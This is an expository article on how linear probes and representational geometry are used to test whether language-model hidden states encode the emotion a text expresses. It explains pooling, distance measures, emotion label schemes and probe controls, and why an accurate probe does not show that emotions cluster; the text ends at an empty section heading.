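# Linear Probes and Representational Geometry as Tests of Emotion Encoding in Language Models

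## Hidden states, emotion labels and the two questions

Linear probes and representational geometry are two methods for studying what happens inside a language model when it processes a text. A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. To make each prediction, it computes long lists of numbers called hidden states, which contain much information about the text so far, often including the emotion it expresses. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a label such as "grief" from a weighted sum of these numbers. Researchers who study representational geometry treat the same numbers as coordinates, so that each text is a point in a space, and look at which texts lie near each other.

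In 2025 and 2026, several groups used linear probes and representational geometry to study emotion in language models. The results from the two methods did not always agree, which can happen because the methods address different questions.

"Emotion" here means emotion expressed in a text. A person reads or writes a story and labels it "grief", and the researcher then looks for traces of that label in the model's hidden states. Keeman (2026) states in *Whether, Not Which* that such traces do not show that a model experiences or understands emotion, and Iyer, Koyejo and Shani (2026) state the same limit on their own results in *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations*. None of these experiments directly addresses whether a model has feelings, which is a separate question.

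### From a text to one vector

A model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, write $h_t^{(l)}$ for the hidden state of token $t$ at layer $l$, and each layer works by addition:

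$$h_t^{(l)} = h_t^{(l-1)} + a_t^{(l)} + m_t^{(l)}$$

Here $a$ is the output of attention, the step that brings in information from other tokens, and $m$ is the output of a feed-forward network, which works on one token at a time. Each layer adds to the old vector rather than replacing it, so information from an early layer can survive to the last.

Llama-3.2-1B, a small Meta model that Keeman studied, has 16 layers, and each of its hidden states is a vector of 2,048 numbers. A 120-token story therefore produces about 246,000 numbers at each layer and almost four million in all. The larger models in the same study have 3,584 or 4,096 numbers per hidden state.

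Both methods need one vector per text, however, and a layer supplies one per token. Some rule has to reduce the many to one, as Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, point out; the usual name for this is pooling. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) gives a tidy way to write it. Stack the hidden states of a text at one layer into a table with a row for each token and a column for each coordinate, and pooling is any operation that turns the table into a single row. Last-token pooling keeps the bottom row. Mean pooling averages down each column, and max pooling takes the largest number in each column. (The vocabulary is not quite settled. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), "max pooling" means applying the probe's weights to every token separately and keeping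 the highest score, so the maximum comes after the probe and not before it.)

Keeping only the last token's row out of 120 works because attention in these models runs backwards, so a token cannot draw on anything that comes after it. The hidden state of a story's first word is the same whether the story ends in a funeral or a wedding. The last token is the only one that follows all the others, and *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations* (2025) notes that attention can gather information from them there.

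Most of the emotion studies put the story inside a prompt that asks for the emotion, then read the hidden state at the point where the model is about to answer. Tak and colleagues designed their prompt so that the next token should be the emotion word. They expected the strongest signal at the last token because the model makes its prediction directly from it. When they checked the last five tokens in Llama-3.2-1B, the signal did grow towards the end. Keeman reuses their format, which consists of two worked examples, the story and then "Answer:", and reads the hidden state at the colon. Iyer and colleagues ask the model to identify "the single emotion expressed in this text" and read the final position of the input, which may be a formatting token added by the chat template rather than the end of the written prompt. Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations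 in Large Language Models*, also ask the model to classify the emotion, but they average over all the tokens.

The choice of prompt and pooling changes the results, sometimes by a lot. A hidden state at the answer position is the model's state just before it names an emotion, so emotion is likely to be more prominent there than in an average over every token, including commas and articles. Research on other subjects has not produced a standard method either. The colour study found the last token unstable for some models and preferred mean or max pooling. A claim about how a model represents grief is therefore a claim about a particular layer, position and prompt.

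### Distance and angle

Suppose a layer held only two numbers per text, so that each text could be plotted as a point on a sheet of paper. Text A is at (3, 4), text B at (6, 8) and text C at (4, 3).

The ordinary distance between two points $u$ and $v$ is the length of the straight line that joins them,

$$\lVert u-v\rVert=\sqrt{(u_1-v_1)^2+(u_2-v_2)^2}$$

The distance from A to B is $\sqrt{9+16}=5$, and the distance from A to C is $\sqrt{1+1}\approx 1.4$, so C is A's nearest neighbour.

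Cosine similarity ignores how far out the points lie and compares only the directions in which they lie, seen from the origin at (0, 0):

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u_1v_1+u_2v_2}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

For A and B this gives $(18+32)/(5\times 10)=1$, the highest possible value, because B lies in exactly the same direction as A, only twice as far from the origin. For A and C it gives $24/25=0.96$. B is therefore closer to A than C is by cosine similarity, so the two measures give A different nearest neighbours. A text at (−4, 3) would have cosine similarity 0 with A because its direction is perpendicular to A's.

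With 2,048 coordinates the formulas stay the same and the sums just have 2,048 terms. Nobody can picture the space, but every pair of texts still has one distance and one cosine similarity, and those numbers are all that the later measures use. (The scatter plots in many papers squeeze thousands of dimensions into two, and texts that look close on the page may lie far apart in the full space.)

Scaling every vector to length 1 removes the disagreement between the measures. Multiplying out the square gives $\lVert u-v\rVert^2 = 2-2\cos(u,v)$, so a higher cosine always means a shorter distance. Iyer and colleagues scale their hidden states this way before grouping them.

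### Three ways to label an emotion

Researchers need emotion labels before they can say that a model's hidden states reflect emotion, and those labels come from people with different ideas of what an emotion is.

The American psychologist Robert Plutchik proposed eight primary emotions: joy, trust, fear, surprise, sadness, disgust, anger and anticipation. He drew them as petals on a wheel, with similar emotions side by side and opposites, such as joy and sadness, across from each other. Each emotion has three degrees of intensity. *PyPlutchik* (Semeraro, Vilella and Ruffo, 2021) lists pensiveness as mild sadness and grief as intense sadness, and annoyance as mild anger and rage as intense anger. Keeman uses the most intense form of each of the eight emotions, so the labels in that study include terror, loathing and ecstasy.

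*GoEmotions* (Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues, 2020) uses a much finer set of labels. The researchers collected 58,009 English Reddit comments and had raters mark which of 27 emotions the writer expressed, or "neutral" if they were sure of none. At least three people rated each comment. They could choose several emotions, though 83% of the comments ended up with only one. The researchers developed the list through pilot rounds in which raters could suggest missing emotions, and kept it short enough that no two labels would be too hard to tell apart. Some emotions are far rarer than others, with admiration appearing 30 times as often as grief. The 27 can also be merged into broader sets. Iyer and colleagues use the full 28 labels (the 27 plus neutral), a set of seven (anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise, neutral) and a set of four (positive, negative, ambiguous, neutral).

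GoEmotions and Plutchik divide emotions differently. GoEmotions labels grief and sadness separately, while Plutchik treats them as one emotion at two strengths. A model whose hidden states don't distinguish them therefore does badly by the GoEmotions standard but well by Plutchik's.

Emotions can also be labeled by their position on two scales, valence and arousal, instead of by category. Valence is how pleasant an emotion is, and arousal is how activated or calm it is. In the classic version, *A Circumplex Model of Affect*, Russell (1980) argued that emotion words fall on a circle, with pleasure at 0°, arousal at 90°, displeasure at 180° and sleepiness at 270°. In one test, he asked 36 students to arrange eight such words around a circle so that opposite feelings were opposite each other and similar ones were close together. Ten produced exactly the predicted order, and most of the rest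 came near it. According to Choi and Weber, later researchers often prefer a V to a circle because strongly pleasant and strongly unpleasant emotions both tend to be arousing.

Unlike emotion labels alone, Russell's map gives an idea of how far apart emotions should lie. It places "sad" and "angry" well toward the unpleasant side, with "angry" much higher in arousal. Grief and rage should therefore be closer to each other than either is to joy, which makes them a fairly demanding pair to test.

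### Four stories

Keeman's study opens with a kitchen table set for two. One plate is untouched, the coffee is cold, and a man's photo and a small urn sit across from the woman's seat. A human reader recognises grief, although the text contains no emotion words. A program that counts emotional vocabulary finds only "cold", which describes the coffee. Keeman's rage story also conveys emotion through the situation, with papers scattered across a conference table after a falsified report comes to light.

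Earlier studies had mostly used texts that name the feeling, with phrases like "I was devastated" or "she was furious". Put one of each beside Keeman's two and there are four stories:

| | Told with emotion words | Told through the situation alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Grief** | A woman says she is devastated by her husband's death | The table set for two, the photo and the urn |
| **Rage** | A man says he is furious that a colleague lied to him | The scattered papers and the falsified report |

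Running all four through a model and taking one hidden state for each at the same layer and position gives four points in a space of a few thousand dimensions. We can ask two questions about them.

One question is whether a classifier can tell grief from rage. Testing this takes many more than four stories. The researcher trains a linear probe on the hidden states from some of them and tests it on the rest. If the probe does well on the new stories, emotion is linearly decodable from the hidden states. But the grief stories above happen at home and the rage stories at work, so a probe that had only learned to tell home from work would also do well. Keeman guards against this by writing each emotion in three different settings, so that grief, for example, also follows the ruin of a career or the end of a relationship.

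The second question is whether emotion or wording has more influence on which stories lie close together. If the two grief stories lie closer to each other than to the rage stories, and likewise for rage, then emotion organises the space more than wording does. If the stories with emotion words instead lie together on one side and those without them on the other, then wording organises it more, and the story of the woman at her kitchen table lies nearer to the story of the falsified report than to the other widow's story. Keeman phrases this question as whether emotion is the "primary organizing principle" of the space. The comparison with a rival feature matters because almost any feature of a text will have some small effect on where it lies.

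Readers often confuse the two questions and take a high probe score as evidence of an "emotion space" in which sad texts lie in one region and angry texts in another. The papers sometimes encourage this reading. Choi and Weber train a classifier for every pair of emotions and use its accuracy as the distance between the two, because they take high accuracy to mean "well-separated activation clusters". They report that their main findings also hold with cosine distance, which supports their map better because it measures distance directly. Accuracy alone cannot support the map. It stops at 100%, so two emotions that a classifier can only just separate without error get the same "distance" as two at opposite ends of the space. A probe could also sort all four stories correctly by emotion even if the nearest neighbour of each grief story was a story about rage.

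## What a linear probe shows

### The probe and its scores

For a two-way question, such as grief or rage, the usual linear probe is logistic regression, which turns the weighted sum of a hidden state's coordinates into a probability:

$$p(\text{grief}\mid h)=\sigma(w^\top h+b),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

$h$ is the hidden state, $w$ holds one weight per coordinate, and $b$ is a constant that shifts the threshold. The function $\sigma$ converts the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. A sum of 0 gives 0.5, and a sum of 2 gives 0.88. The points where the sum is 0 form a flat boundary, and $w$ is perpendicular to it. With more than two emotions, the probe has a separate set of weights for each, and the softmax function turns the sums into probabilities that add up to 1.

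Training changes only $w$ and $b$. The language model itself stays frozen, so it can't adapt to the task. Because the probe may have thousands of weights and only a few hundred texts to learn from, researchers usually add a penalty on large weights, known as L2 regularisation:

$$\min_{w,b}\;-\sum_i \log p(y_i\mid h_i)+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$$

The first term is small when the probe gives each text's true label $y_i$ a high probability. The second term penalizes large weights, which limits how closely the probe can fit the quirks of individual texts. The researcher sets the balance between the two terms with $\lambda$.

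Two scores recur in the emotion studies. AUROC compares pairs. Suppose a probe gives three grief stories probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two rage stories 0.6 and 0.1. Of the six possible pairs of one grief and one rage story, the grief story scores higher in five, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. For eight emotions, a common method is to compute one AUROC for each emotion against all the others and average them, and guessing still scores 0.5. (Keeman sets eight-way AUROCs beside a "chance baseline" of 12.5%, which is the chance level for accuracy.)

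Macro F1 is used when categories differ in size. It is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each category. A category's F1 score is $2PR/(P+R)$, where $P$ is precision and $R$ is recall. For grief, precision is the share of texts labeled grief that are grief, and recall is the share of grief texts that the probe labels correctly. In a set of 97 admiring comments and three grieving ones, roughly their ratio in GoEmotions, a probe that labels every comment "admiration" is 97% accurate. Its F1 is 0.98 for admiration and 0 for grief, so its macro F1 is only 0.49.

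### Why only new texts count

A high score on the training texts is no evidence about emotion, because in so many dimensions a probe can fit any labels. Suppose we want $w^\top h_i+b$ to equal 1 for every grief story and −1 for every other story. With $n$ texts and $d$ coordinates, that gives $n$ equations in $d+1$ unknowns, the $d$ weights and the constant $b$. If $n$ is at most $d+1$ and the points are in general position (no accidental alignments, such as three points on one line in a plane), the equations have a solution whichever stories we label as grief.

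The American information theorist Thomas Cover worked out in 1965 what happens with more points. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the result by adding one point at a time. Let $C(n,N)$ be the number of two-way labellings of $n$ points in $N$ dimensions that some flat boundary through the origin can produce. Now add a point. If a boundary for an old labelling can pass exactly through the new point, a tiny nudge either way puts that point on either side, and the old labelling yields two new ones. If not, it yields one. Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one dimension of freedom, so there are $C(n,N-1)$ labellings that yield two. Hence

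$$C(n+1,N)=C(n,N)+C(n,N-1),\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad C(n,N)=2\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\binom{n-1}{i}$$

The constant $b$ lets the boundary lie away from the origin and counts as one extra dimension, so $N=d+1$ for a probe. In two dimensions, a straight line can produce all 8 labellings of three points but only 14 of the 16 labellings of four. If the four points are the corners of a square, the two labellings it cannot produce are those that give one label to one pair of opposite corners and the other label to the other pair.

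Keeman's test for emotional content uses 96 emotional stories and 96 neutral ones, and one of the models has 4,096 numbers per hidden state. With 192 points in 4,096 dimensions, a flat boundary can produce any of the $2^{192}$ possible labellings, including one based on whether a story has an even or odd number of letters. With 8,194 texts, it could still produce exactly half of all labellings. Strong regularisation may stop a probe from reaching a perfect training score, but it doesn't make the training score more informative.

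Researchers must therefore test a probe on texts it was not trained on. A probe that has merely fitted arbitrary labels will do no better than chance on these texts. In five-fold cross-validation, researchers split the collection into five parts, train the probe on four, test it on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been the test set once.

A good held-out score shows that some direction in the space carries the label, in texts like those tested. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, put this in general form. The hypothesis in their title is that neural networks represent concepts as directions, and they complain that researchers often state it too loosely for any result to refute it. In their version, a feature is linearly represented if there are weights $W$ and constants $b$ for which

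$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal D}\big[\ell(W h(x)+b,\;y(x))\big]\le\varepsilon$$

Here $h(x)$ is the hidden state for text $x$, $y(x)$ is its label, and $\ell$ is the penalty for a wrong answer. If the penalty is 1 for each mistake, the left side is the average error rate on texts drawn from the collection $\mathcal D$, and $\varepsilon$ is the error we are willing to accept. Such a claim holds for one model, one location inside it, one definition of the label and one collection of texts. The definition of the label can greatly affect the probe's accuracy. Lee and colleagues cite work on a model trained on the board game Othello, where probes were 62–75% accurate at telling black pieces from white but 99% accurate at telling "my" pieces from "yours".

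In their scheme, the claim that the model uses the information is separate and needs a different kind of experiment. The definition also doesn't involve distances between texts.

### What each safeguard rules out

A probe that scores well on held-out texts can't have done so by memorising individual texts. But with a small test set, it may still score well by luck, especially if the researcher tries 32 layers and reports the best. To check for this, the researcher can run a permutation test. This means repeatedly shuffling the labels among the texts, rerunning the whole procedure, including the choice of layer, and counting how often the probe scores as well with shuffled labels as with the real ones.

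Neither precaution helps if another feature of the texts varies with the label. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Qwen3-14B to tell which of three types of reasoning a task called for. On 750 tasks, the probe at layer 32 was 100% accurate in cross-validation, and a permutation test with 5,000 shuffles gave p < 0.0002. But the tasks for each type of reasoning came from a separate dataset with its own wording and layout, so a probe that detected only the dataset would get the same score.

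Sahoo and colleagues go too far in concluding that format explains all of the separation. They subtracted from the hidden states everything that the dataset's identity could predict, and accuracy fell to about 33.5%, which is chance. But dataset and reasoning type are the same label in this collection, so subtracting one also subtracts the other, and accuracy would have dropped to chance even if the model represented reasoning types perfectly. The design can't distinguish format from reasoning type, which is reason enough to distrust the 100% accuracy.

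Control tasks address a related worry, that the probe does the work itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied ELMo, an early language model, with probes that labelled each word's part of speech. For the control they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it wherever the word appeared. Only a probe that memorises words can do well at that. They call the difference between the real and the control score selectivity:

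| Probe | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The two probes score almost the same on the real task, but the network memorises so well that its score is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Dropout, then the most popular way to restrain such probes, did not reliably help. Shrinking the network's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 while barely reducing accuracy.

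Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, agreed that probes need controls but objected to the control task. Real words can change their part of speech ("love" can be a noun or a verb), whereas the control task gives each word one fixed tag, so the ideal way to solve it is pure memorisation. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) still use the method in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, where they define decodability as the held-out score minus the score on a control task.

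Whole stories need a different control because they don't recur the way words do, so a probe that memorised a random label for each story could not reuse those labels on new ones. Researchers have to find some other recurring feature that a probe might exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether copying a hidden state into another run of the model will succeed. States from early in the chain of reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could exploit position. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the real labels only among states at the same position, which leaves position as the only useful information for a probe trained on them. The real probes beat this control by an average of 0.28 AUROC in one model and 0.26 in another. The equivalent for emotion would be to shuffle labels among stories on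 the same topic.

Topic can also leak between the training and test folds. Keeman wrote four stories for each combination of emotion and topic, and describes balancing the emotions across folds but does not mention keeping each topic within one fold. When a grief story about bereavement is in the test fold, other bereavement stories will usually be in the training set, so a probe that only recognised bereavement would label it correctly. Putting all the stories on a topic in the same fold would prevent this.

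Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026), in *Decodable but Not Actionable*, take that precaution with technical drawings described in text. For labels on pairs of shapes, they keep all pairs from one drawing on the same side of the split. They also run their probes on untrained copies of each model, which have random weights. One task was to tell whether a drawing had too few, too many or the right number of geometric constraints. Probes on the eight trained models reached a macro F1 of 0.72 to 0.74, compared with 0.33 for guessing. Probes on the untrained copies reached 0.68 to 0.69, so most of the trained models' score came from information in the input that even a random network passes along.

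A probe for emotion should be compared with a baseline that uses only the words in the text. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) tested such a baseline on 709 short stories about twelve emotions, written by a language model that was told never to name the emotion or use a direct synonym. Barenholtz replaced each story with the average of its words' static vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers that record which other words a word usually appears with. This discards word order and context. The study then used the stories on 75 topics to find a direction for each emotion, and tested it on 25 new topics. Each direction was the mean for that emotion minus the mean for the others, after removing variation that neutral dialogues also showed. The AUROC was 0.84 to 0.88.

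A probe can still rely on vocabulary when the topics are new and the emotion words are missing, because stories about grief share other words even when "grief" never appears. A score of 0.85 on such stories is therefore no evidence that a model has worked out the emotion from the situation, unless it is clearly higher than the score from word vectors. Barenholtz calls the word-vector result a lower bound on what word associations can do, and language models did better in several of the study's other comparisons. A text's choice of words is also arguably part of how it expresses grief.

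### Moving a probe to another kind of text

The most demanding version of the test is to train the probe on one kind of text and score it on another. Neuroscientists have long used the same design on brain scans. Kaplan, Man and Greening (2015), in *Multivariate cross-classification*, describe how a classifier trained in one context and tested in another can reveal whether a brain region holds information that "abstracts across those cognitive contexts". Keeman trained probes on stories with emotion words and tested them on stories without, and the reverse. The AUROC was between 0.81 and 0.96, depending on the model and the direction of transfer.

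If a probe trained on one kind of text also works on another, it can't be relying only on features peculiar to the first. A probe that had only learned to detect the word "devastated", for example, would fail on a story without it. Since the same weights work on both collections, the direction that carries the label must be at least roughly the same in both.

However, a probe trained on one collection can still work on the other because of a feature they share, and Barenholtz's result suggests that vocabulary could be one. Success also doesn't mean that the hidden states themselves are alike, because a probe reads a single direction, and everything else about the hidden state can change with the wording while the probe's answers stay right. *Improving the validity of neuroimaging decoding tests* examined this problem in the brain's primary visual cortex. The researchers trained a classifier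 to tell where a striped pattern appeared while the stripes had one angle, then tested it at other angles. They found that the method produces false positives for "invariance", the idea that the brain's response to one property doesn't depend on another.

A probe's failure on new data is harder to interpret than its success. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) reports a 37.9% drop in performance when probes for language proficiency were tested on texts from outside their training collection. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026), probes that predicted whether a model's answer was correct also did worse on new datasets, yet linear probes trained and tested within each dataset still did well, so the information was present in every dataset but in a different direction. Sometimes the direction still works and only the threshold has shifted.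 If every text in a new dataset scores three points higher than its counterpart in the original, a probe that separates grief from one other emotion may label all the new texts grief. Its accuracy then falls to chance, while its AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores, stays the same.

### From probe scores to an "internal geometry"

In *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, Zhang and Zhong (2025) probed for emotion in seven Qwen3 and LLaMA 3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They had Qwen3-32B label 300,000 Reddit comments as anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise or neutral. Because many comments were neutral, they also had it rewrite some of these to add an emotion and write about 60,000 new posts. After filtering, they had more than 400,000 texts. They trained the probes on the last token's hidden state and kept 10% of the texts for testing. They balanced the test set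 across the seven labels, so guessing would score 14.3%.

Probes on the final layer were 72% to 81% accurate when each text was in the model's chat format. When asked for the emotion directly, the models were 51% to 79% accurate. The gap was 21 percentage points for the smallest model and under 2 for the largest Qwen model. The comparison favours the probes, because they were trained on Qwen3-32B's labels and could learn the patterns in how it labels texts.

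To see where in the network the signal was strongest, they compared five depths in two of the models:

| Depth | Qwen3-4B | LLaMA 3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14.3% | 14.4% |
| 25% | 63.6% | 73.6% |
| 50% | 72.1% | 77.6% |
| 75% | 79.8% | 77.0% |
| 100% | 78.8% | 76.7% |

Zhang and Zhong describe the signal as peaking mid-network. The best of the five depths is the middle one for LLaMA and three quarters of the way through for Qwen. Both peaks are only about one point above the final layer, so it would be equally accurate to say that the signal rises early and then levels off.

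The chance-level score at depth 0 is probably an artefact of the chat format, so it is weak evidence that the emotion comes entirely from the model's processing. Every text ends with the same formatting tokens, and before the first layer the last token's vector represents only that token, so the probe would have received identical input for every text. Barenholtz's averaged word vectors are a better baseline for judging what the processing adds, and they score far above chance.

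Signs of machine writing would also help a probe tell fear texts from neutral ones, because by Zhang and Zhong's counts, Qwen3-32B wrote or rewrote about 77% of the fear texts but only 18% of the neutral ones. Randomly splitting the texts into training and test sets doesn't remove this shortcut. Zhang and Zhong also warn of possible circularity, because Qwen models supplied labels and texts and were among the models studied.

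Their probe is also a small two-layer neural network rather than a linear probe, and they report no control task. Hewitt and Liang found that networks of this kind are very good at memorising. A linear probe might do nearly as well on these hidden states, but that would need testing. Lee and colleagues stress the difference between information that is present and information that is linearly decodable, and these accuracies are evidence about whether the information is present.

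Zhang and Zhong's boldest claim is that the models develop a "surprisingly well-defined internal geometry of emotion". Their evidence is a set of maps, made by reducing the probe's seven output probabilities for each text to two dimensions. Each emotion forms its own cloud, though anger and disgust nearly coincide and joy lies near surprise. The clouds are tighter in larger models. Because the maps are made from the probe's outputs, they do not show the models' hidden states.

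A map of a classifier's answers will show separate clusters whenever the classifier is accurate, because training pushes the answers apart. If the probe gives two texts a 95% probability of sadness and splits the rest in the same way, they land on the same spot, however far apart their hidden states were. The seven probabilities discard every difference in topic, length or wording that did not affect the probe's answer, but emotion would have to outweigh those differences to organise the hidden-state space. The overlap of anger and disgust shows that the probe confuses them, perhaps because their hidden states are similar or because Qwen3-32B applied the two labels inconsistently.

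The study does not measure geometry directly. It reports no distances or cosine similarities between hidden states and does not test whether they form groups. Its results are not evidence for an emotional geometry, though they do not rule one out. Iyer and colleagues, by contrast, test the grouping of hidden states separately and use probes to look for label information that may survive where the categories are not cleanly separated. Keeman, reviewing earlier work, nevertheless gives Zhang and Zhong's maps the stronger reading and credits them with showing that emotional signals "form clusters in representation space".

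## Why a decodable concept need not organise the space

Other researchers, like Zhang and Zhong, infer an arrangement from an accurate probe. Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) do so explicitly in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*. They gave a Llama model with 3 billion parameters short descriptions such as "The cup is above the table" and trained linear probes to classify the spatial relation. The probes were almost perfect. They write that successful probing implies that the hidden states for the different relations are "linearly separable and form clusters". Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, similarly treat strong linear probe scores across datasets as a sign of a "universal emotional subspace".

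A near-perfect linear probe implies that the classes are linearly separable, or nearly so, but not that they form clusters. "Subspace" is a safer word than "cluster" because a subspace can be a single direction out of thousands, though this also makes the word compatible with almost any arrangement of the texts.

### What "organised" can mean

Researchers who say a space is organised by emotion may be making any of at least five claims, some of which can be true while others are false.

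One is that emotion accounts for a large share of the variance. The total variance of a set of hidden states is their average squared distance from their common mean $\mu$. To find the part that belongs to a label, move every text to the mean of its own label, $\mu_k$, and compute the variance again. With $p_k$ for the fraction of texts that carry label $k$, the share is

$$R=\frac{\sum_k p_k\lVert\mu_k-\mu\rVert^2}{\frac1n\sum_i\lVert h_i-\mu\rVert^2}$$

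It is 0 if all the label means coincide and 1 if texts with the same label have identical hidden states.

Another claim is that the texts closest to a grief story are mostly other grief stories. This is a local property, so it would still hold if grief stories formed ten separate clusters scattered across the space, one for each kind of loss.

A stricter test is to let an algorithm such as k-means group the texts by distance without seeing the labels, then check whether its groups match the emotions. Iyer and colleagues point out that this measures something different from a probe. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) compares the two methods on the layers of image-recognition networks, using 300 classes of image. The clusters revealed differences between the later layers that probe accuracy could not, because it had already levelled off.

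Researchers who say emotion organises the space may also mean that the distances between emotions match a prediction, such as the one from Russell's circle. The prediction can hold even if the emotions overlap too heavily for any algorithm to find them as groups, because their averages can still fall in the right order. Lee and colleagues list an example from outside emotion, work which found that GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in a circle.

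The last claim, Keeman's "primary organizing principle", requires emotion to score higher than wording, topic or length on whichever measure is used. It is the hardest claim to establish because the result depends on which other features the researcher thought to measure.

### The inference, step by step

Written out in full, the argument from "decodable" to "organised" runs through four statements:

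1. A linear probe accurately predicts the emotion of new texts.
2. Texts with different emotions lie on different sides of a flat boundary.
3. Texts with the same emotion lie close together and far from the rest.
4. Emotion has more influence than other features on where texts lie.

Statement 2 follows from statement 1, except for the few texts that the probe gets wrong, because a linear probe is such a boundary. Statement 3 doesn't follow from statement 2. Two villages on either side of a national border may be a mile apart while each is hundreds of miles from its own capital. The border separates the two countries perfectly, but we can't infer from it how far anyone lives from a compatriot.

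Statement 4 does not follow from statement 3 either. Even if grief stories form a tight group, the groups for different emotions may all lie inside much larger groups that reflect wording.

### Stretching the space

The gap between statements 2 and 3 is easiest to see by changing the distances while leaving the probe's answers alone. Take a probe with weights $w$, and multiply every hidden state by an invertible matrix $A$. Such a matrix can rotate the space and stretch or squash it along any direction, and another matrix, $A^{-1}$, undoes the change. The new hidden states are $h'=Ah$. Now give the probe the weights $w'=(A^{-1})^\top w$. Its output for each text is

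$$w'^\top h'=w^\top A^{-1}A\,h=w^\top h$$

Every score is unchanged, so the accuracy and AUROC are too. But the distance between two texts changes from $\lVert u-v\rVert$ to $\lVert A(u-v)\rVert$, and we can choose $A$ to make it larger or smaller by any factor.

When a representation has more dimensions than there are texts, an invertible linear map can rearrange the texts almost freely. Keeman's 192 stories in 4,096 dimensions will normally be linearly independent, meaning none is a weighted sum of the others. An invertible matrix can then move them to any other 192 linearly independent points. One matrix could cluster them tightly by emotion, and another by title length. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) shows that any measure for comparing two networks that ignores invertible linear maps gives the same result for every representation with at least as many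 dimensions as examples.

A formula makes the contrast exact. Suppose the hidden states for grief and for rage each form a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud. The vector $D$ is the difference between the two means, and both clouds have the same spread, given by a covariance matrix $S$, whose diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate. A probe with weights $w$ turns each hidden state into one number. On that scale the means are $w^\top D$ apart and the noise has standard deviation $\sqrt{w^\top S w}$. With the threshold halfway between the means, the probe makes a mistake only when noise carries a text more than half the gap in the wrong direction. The best weights are $w=S^{-1}D$, and they give

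$$\text{accuracy}=\Phi\!\left(\tfrac12\sqrt{D^\top S^{-1}D}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$, and the two emotions are equally common. *Pivotal Estimation of Linear Discriminant Analysis in High Dimensions* (2023) gives the same result as an error rate. After the map $A$, the difference becomes $AD$ and the covariance $ASA^\top$. The $A$s cancel inside the square root, and the accuracy stays put. *Notes on the Theory of Statistical Symbol Recognition* (2026) relies on the same invariance for clouds with different spreads.

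The average squared distance between two texts is $2\,\mathrm{tr}(S)$ if they have the same emotion and $2\,\mathrm{tr}(S)+D^\top D$ if they have different emotions, where $\mathrm{tr}(S)$ is the sum of the variances of all the coordinates. A distance therefore includes the noise from every coordinate, even those unrelated to emotion, to which a probe can give zero weight.

Tehenan and colleagues also claim that a probe's weights approximate the difference between the class means. By the formula, this is true if the noise is equal and independent in all directions, but it can fail otherwise. Suppose two coordinates each have noise with a standard deviation of 1, the correlation between them is 0.9, and the classes differ by 1 in the first coordinate only. The best probe weights the coordinates in the ratio 1 to −0.9, because subtracting the second cancels much of the noise in the first, even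 though the second carries no information about the class by itself. This probe is 87% accurate, compared with 69% for one that uses only the first coordinate, and its direction is 42° away from the difference between the means. A probe's weights can therefore be a poor guide even to where the classes lie relative to each other.

The stretching argument applies in full only to probes without regularisation. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, note that rotating or shifting the hidden states does not affect the accuracy of a probe with an L2 penalty. Shrinking one axis may affect it, because the penalty grows with the square of the weights. If the emotion axis shrinks to a tenth of its length, the probe needs a weight ten times as large on that axis to produce the same output, and the penalty on that weight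 is a hundred times as large. A regularised probe's score therefore contains some information about scale.

Harvey and colleagues argue for a "tight link" between geometry and decoding. They show that the agreement between two networks' best readouts, averaged over a broad enough range of things to decode, equals a standard measure of how similar the networks' geometries are. Decoding therefore constrains geometry, but the constraint comes from averaging over many labels. Emotion is only one label, so decoding it well leaves most of the geometry undetermined.

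*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, reports the argument that a network could apply an invertible linear map to its representations without changing its behaviour, because a linear layer placed directly after the map could undo it. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) makes a similar point about a language model's final hidden state and concludes that ordinary angles there depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates, which raises the problem of which distance is the right one. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes the hypothesis as "not one hypothesis but a family", whose members differ in which representations they treat as the same. Unregularised decodability treats $h$ and $Ah$ as the same, even though $A$ can change which texts are close together.

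### An example in 1,000 dimensions

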